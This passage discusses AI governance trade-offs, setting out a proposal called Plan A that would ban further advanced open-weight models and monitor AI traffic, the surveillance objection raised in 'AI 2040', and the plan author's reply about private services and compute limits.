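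A high public baseline could also help people build weapons or break into computers. Hosted access allows filters and identity checks, but it requires someone to watch what users do. Plan A would ban further advanced open-weight models and give its inspectors physical access to most AI traffic. *AI 2040* objects that governments could then monitor nearly everything people do with AI. The plan would let services that guaranteed not to keep users' data run on at most 100,000 chips' worth of computing worldwide, one-millionth of the limit for services with no such protection. The plan's author replied that the plan would still work reasonably well with many more private services and without the ban on open weights. These changes would protect users from surveillance, but nobody could withdraw an open model if someone found a dangerous use for it.
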